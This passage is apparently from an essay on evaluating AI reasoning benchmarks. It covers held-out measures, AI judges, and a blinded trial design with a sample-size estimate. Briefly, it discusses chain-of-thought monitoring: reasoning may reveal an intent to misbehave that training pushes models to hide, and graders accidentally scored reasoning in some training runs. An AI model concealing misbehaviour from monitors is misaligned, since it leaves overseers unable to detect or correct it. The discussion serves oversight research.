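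### A measure that stays out of training

A private audit set in the same format can't show whether an improvement extends beyond that format. Builders also need a different measure of the same quality, one that developers don't use for training or for choosing between model versions. If the benchmark tests how well a model rates objections, the second measure could be the quality of the objections the model writes, as judged by experts who didn't rate the benchmark's items.

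Such a measure is informative because different aspects of good reasoning often don't improve together. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports experiments in which models were trained on one measure and tested on another. About half the time, training left the other measure unchanged or made it worse. But training for consistency on conceptual questions also reduced conceptual confusion. The post describes its results as preliminary. If they hold more generally, a gain on both measures would be good evidence of broader improvement, while a gain on only one might be real but narrow.

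AI judges make such measures cheaper, but they may be reliable only if no model is trained against them. The post's best judge correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings on hard conceptual questions, and it was unclear whether the correlation would hold once a model was trained against the judge.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also serve as an independent measure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training discourages the model from showing in its answers. A developer who rewards better-looking reasoning might lose that information, but leaving the reasoning ungraded gives up a possible source of training feedback.

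A measure meant to stay out of training can enter it unintentionally. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how automated graders accidentally scored written reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the scoring hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Developers who promise to keep a measure out of training should therefore check what their graders receive.

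### Testing whether people do better work

None of these safeguards shows that training on the benchmark leads to better research, which is the reason for building it. A trial could test this directly. Each expert would do two conceptual tasks, such as finding the main weakness in an alignment proposal or comparing two AI governance policies. They would use the original model for one task and the version trained on the benchmark for the other, in random order. Assessors who had no part in the benchmark would then grade the work. Neither the experts nor the assessors would know which version had been used.

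The two versions of the model should differ only in their training on the benchmark, or general progress could explain the result. The organisers could plant an error in some tasks. Checking whether the expert found it would depend less on the assessors' tastes, and would help show whether the trained model had improved the reasoning or only the prose.

The number of experts the trial needs depends on how small an improvement it has to detect. Suppose assessors grade the work from 0 to 10, and the difference between an expert's two grades has a standard deviation of 2 points. The trial would need about 32 experts for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 1 point, and about 126 for the same chance of detecting half a point. If each task took half a day, those 126 experts would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total, and grading would take additional time.

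Cooper and colleagues report no such trial in their announcement of the index, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested only the model's ratings. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing the final purpose. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors assess the agents' attempts. But the agents worked alone, and the study didn't compare a model before and after training.
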